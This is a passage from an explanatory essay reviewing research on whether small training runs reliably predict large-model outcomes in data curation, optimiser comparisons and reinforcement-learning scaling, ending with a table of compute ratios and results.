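*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that some results from small runs fail to hold at large scale because of how researchers set up the small runs. Labs usually train every small model with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but they tune the large model's settings to its data. In one case, slightly raising the learning rate reversed which of two datasets looked better at the same model size.

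With standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation of less than 0.75 with the ranking for a larger, tuned model. With much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92, even though the small models became worse language models. Wang and colleagues needed more than 20,000 training runs to establish this, but a lab that already knows the result can lower its learning rates without using extra compute. This is an example of the extrapolation factor x rising because of thought instead of larger experiments.

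Optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters, have a similar history. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimisers with the standard one, AdamW. Inventors of new optimisers had often claimed to double training speed, but much of that gain came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting AdamW's learning rate alone doubled its speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best new optimisers were 1.4 times as fast in models with 100 million parameters and 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion.

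If that trend continued to frontier scale, the advantage would disappear. But Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the decline may come from poor settings in the larger models. They derived how the learning rate and related settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. Three new optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings followed these rules, but the advantage quickly vanished when they followed incorrect ones.

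Nobody has fully reconciled the two results, which come from different set-ups. Qiu and colleagues explain that such disputes are hard to settle because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% error in loss can become a 40% error in estimated compute, which is as large as the entire disputed advantage. Muon, one of the optimisers, has since been used to train models with a trillion parameters, so it works at that size, but this doesn't show how much compute it saves.

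Tests over very narrow ranges of model size are less informative. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found almost the same ranking of optimisers at 210 million parameters as at 124 million, but a company would rarely need to extrapolate by so little.

The "large" models in all these controlled comparisons are small enough that a frontier company could treat each one as a small experiment. The largest in *DataDecide* took about 6 × 10^20 operations, and a run of 10^26 takes more than 100,000 times as many. The tests therefore show that rankings often hold when compute grows 40- to 60-fold, but not whether they hold over the next five orders of magnitude, where problems such as the one MiniMax found in its hybrid design may appear.

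### Tests in post-training

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than pretraining because a model learns from its own attempts, so its training data changes as it improves. The share of problems it solves also cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. One number sets the level at which the curve flattens, and two others set how soon and how steeply it rises.

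The experiments used more than 400,000 hours of chip time in total. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted performance up to 45,000. Some methods that led early had lower ceilings and would lose in longer runs, but researchers could see this in advance from the fitted curves. A small change in numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

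These predictions are more limited than those in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues extended runs by a factor of two or three with the same model, and did not test whether a small model's results predict a large one's. The close fits were for stable methods, and some of the variants they tried became unstable after about 4,000 hours. A lab could use this approach to stop unpromising runs early, but it would still need to start with a model of the right size.

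*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports weaker results over an even shorter extrapolation. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. Predictions held for mathematics, which the models were trained on, but were less reliable for coding and planning. One version kept improving steadily while another levelled off, and the two kinds of curve had looked alike through step 200. This is a problem for a company that wants general abilities from reinforcement learning, because success on the training problems is easier to forecast than success on other tasks.

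The longest extrapolations in reinforcement learning come from games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small game-playing networks from scratch and predicted results at 10 and 100 times the compute. In the game Craftax, the settings they predicted for a run ten times larger scored 63.5, while the best settings they found by searching scored 64.8. The average score did not follow a smooth trend, but a measure of how often one agent beats another did, and it allowed good predictions at up to 100 times the compute.

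Even in this simple case, Zheng and colleagues found that over one range of compute, the best network size in Craftax shrank as compute grew. They link this to how an agent can get stuck on skills it has already learned before it picks up new ones, and argue that some environments may have no scaling law.

People designed the experiments in all of these tests, so the results show how well humans extrapolate, and automated researchers might do better. The compute ratios below are approximate. For pretraining, they assume that data grows in proportion to model size, except in the comparison of optimisers at 124 and 210 million parameters.

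| Test | Compute of large run relative to small | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data, by benchmark score (Magnusson and colleagues) | 44 times | Right in about 80% of pairs |
| Choosing data, by probability of the right answer (Magnusson and colleagues) | 10,000 times | Right in over 80% of pairs on five benchmarks |
| Ranking data, with very low learning rates (Wang and colleagues) | 64 times | Correlation above 0.95 |
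| Speed of new optimisers (Wen and colleagues) | 85 times | Advantage fell from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold |
| Speed of new optimisers, with derived scaling rules (Qiu and colleagues) | 54 times | Advantage stayed near 1.4-fold |
| Ranking optimisers (*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*) | 1.7 times | Almost unchanged |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics (Khatri and colleagues) | 2 to 3 times | Close match for stable methods |
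| Reinforcement learning across subjects (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) | Nearly 2 times | Held for mathematics, less reliable for coding and planning |
| Reinforcement learning in games (Zheng and colleagues) | 10 and 100 times | Good predictions with a suitable measure |
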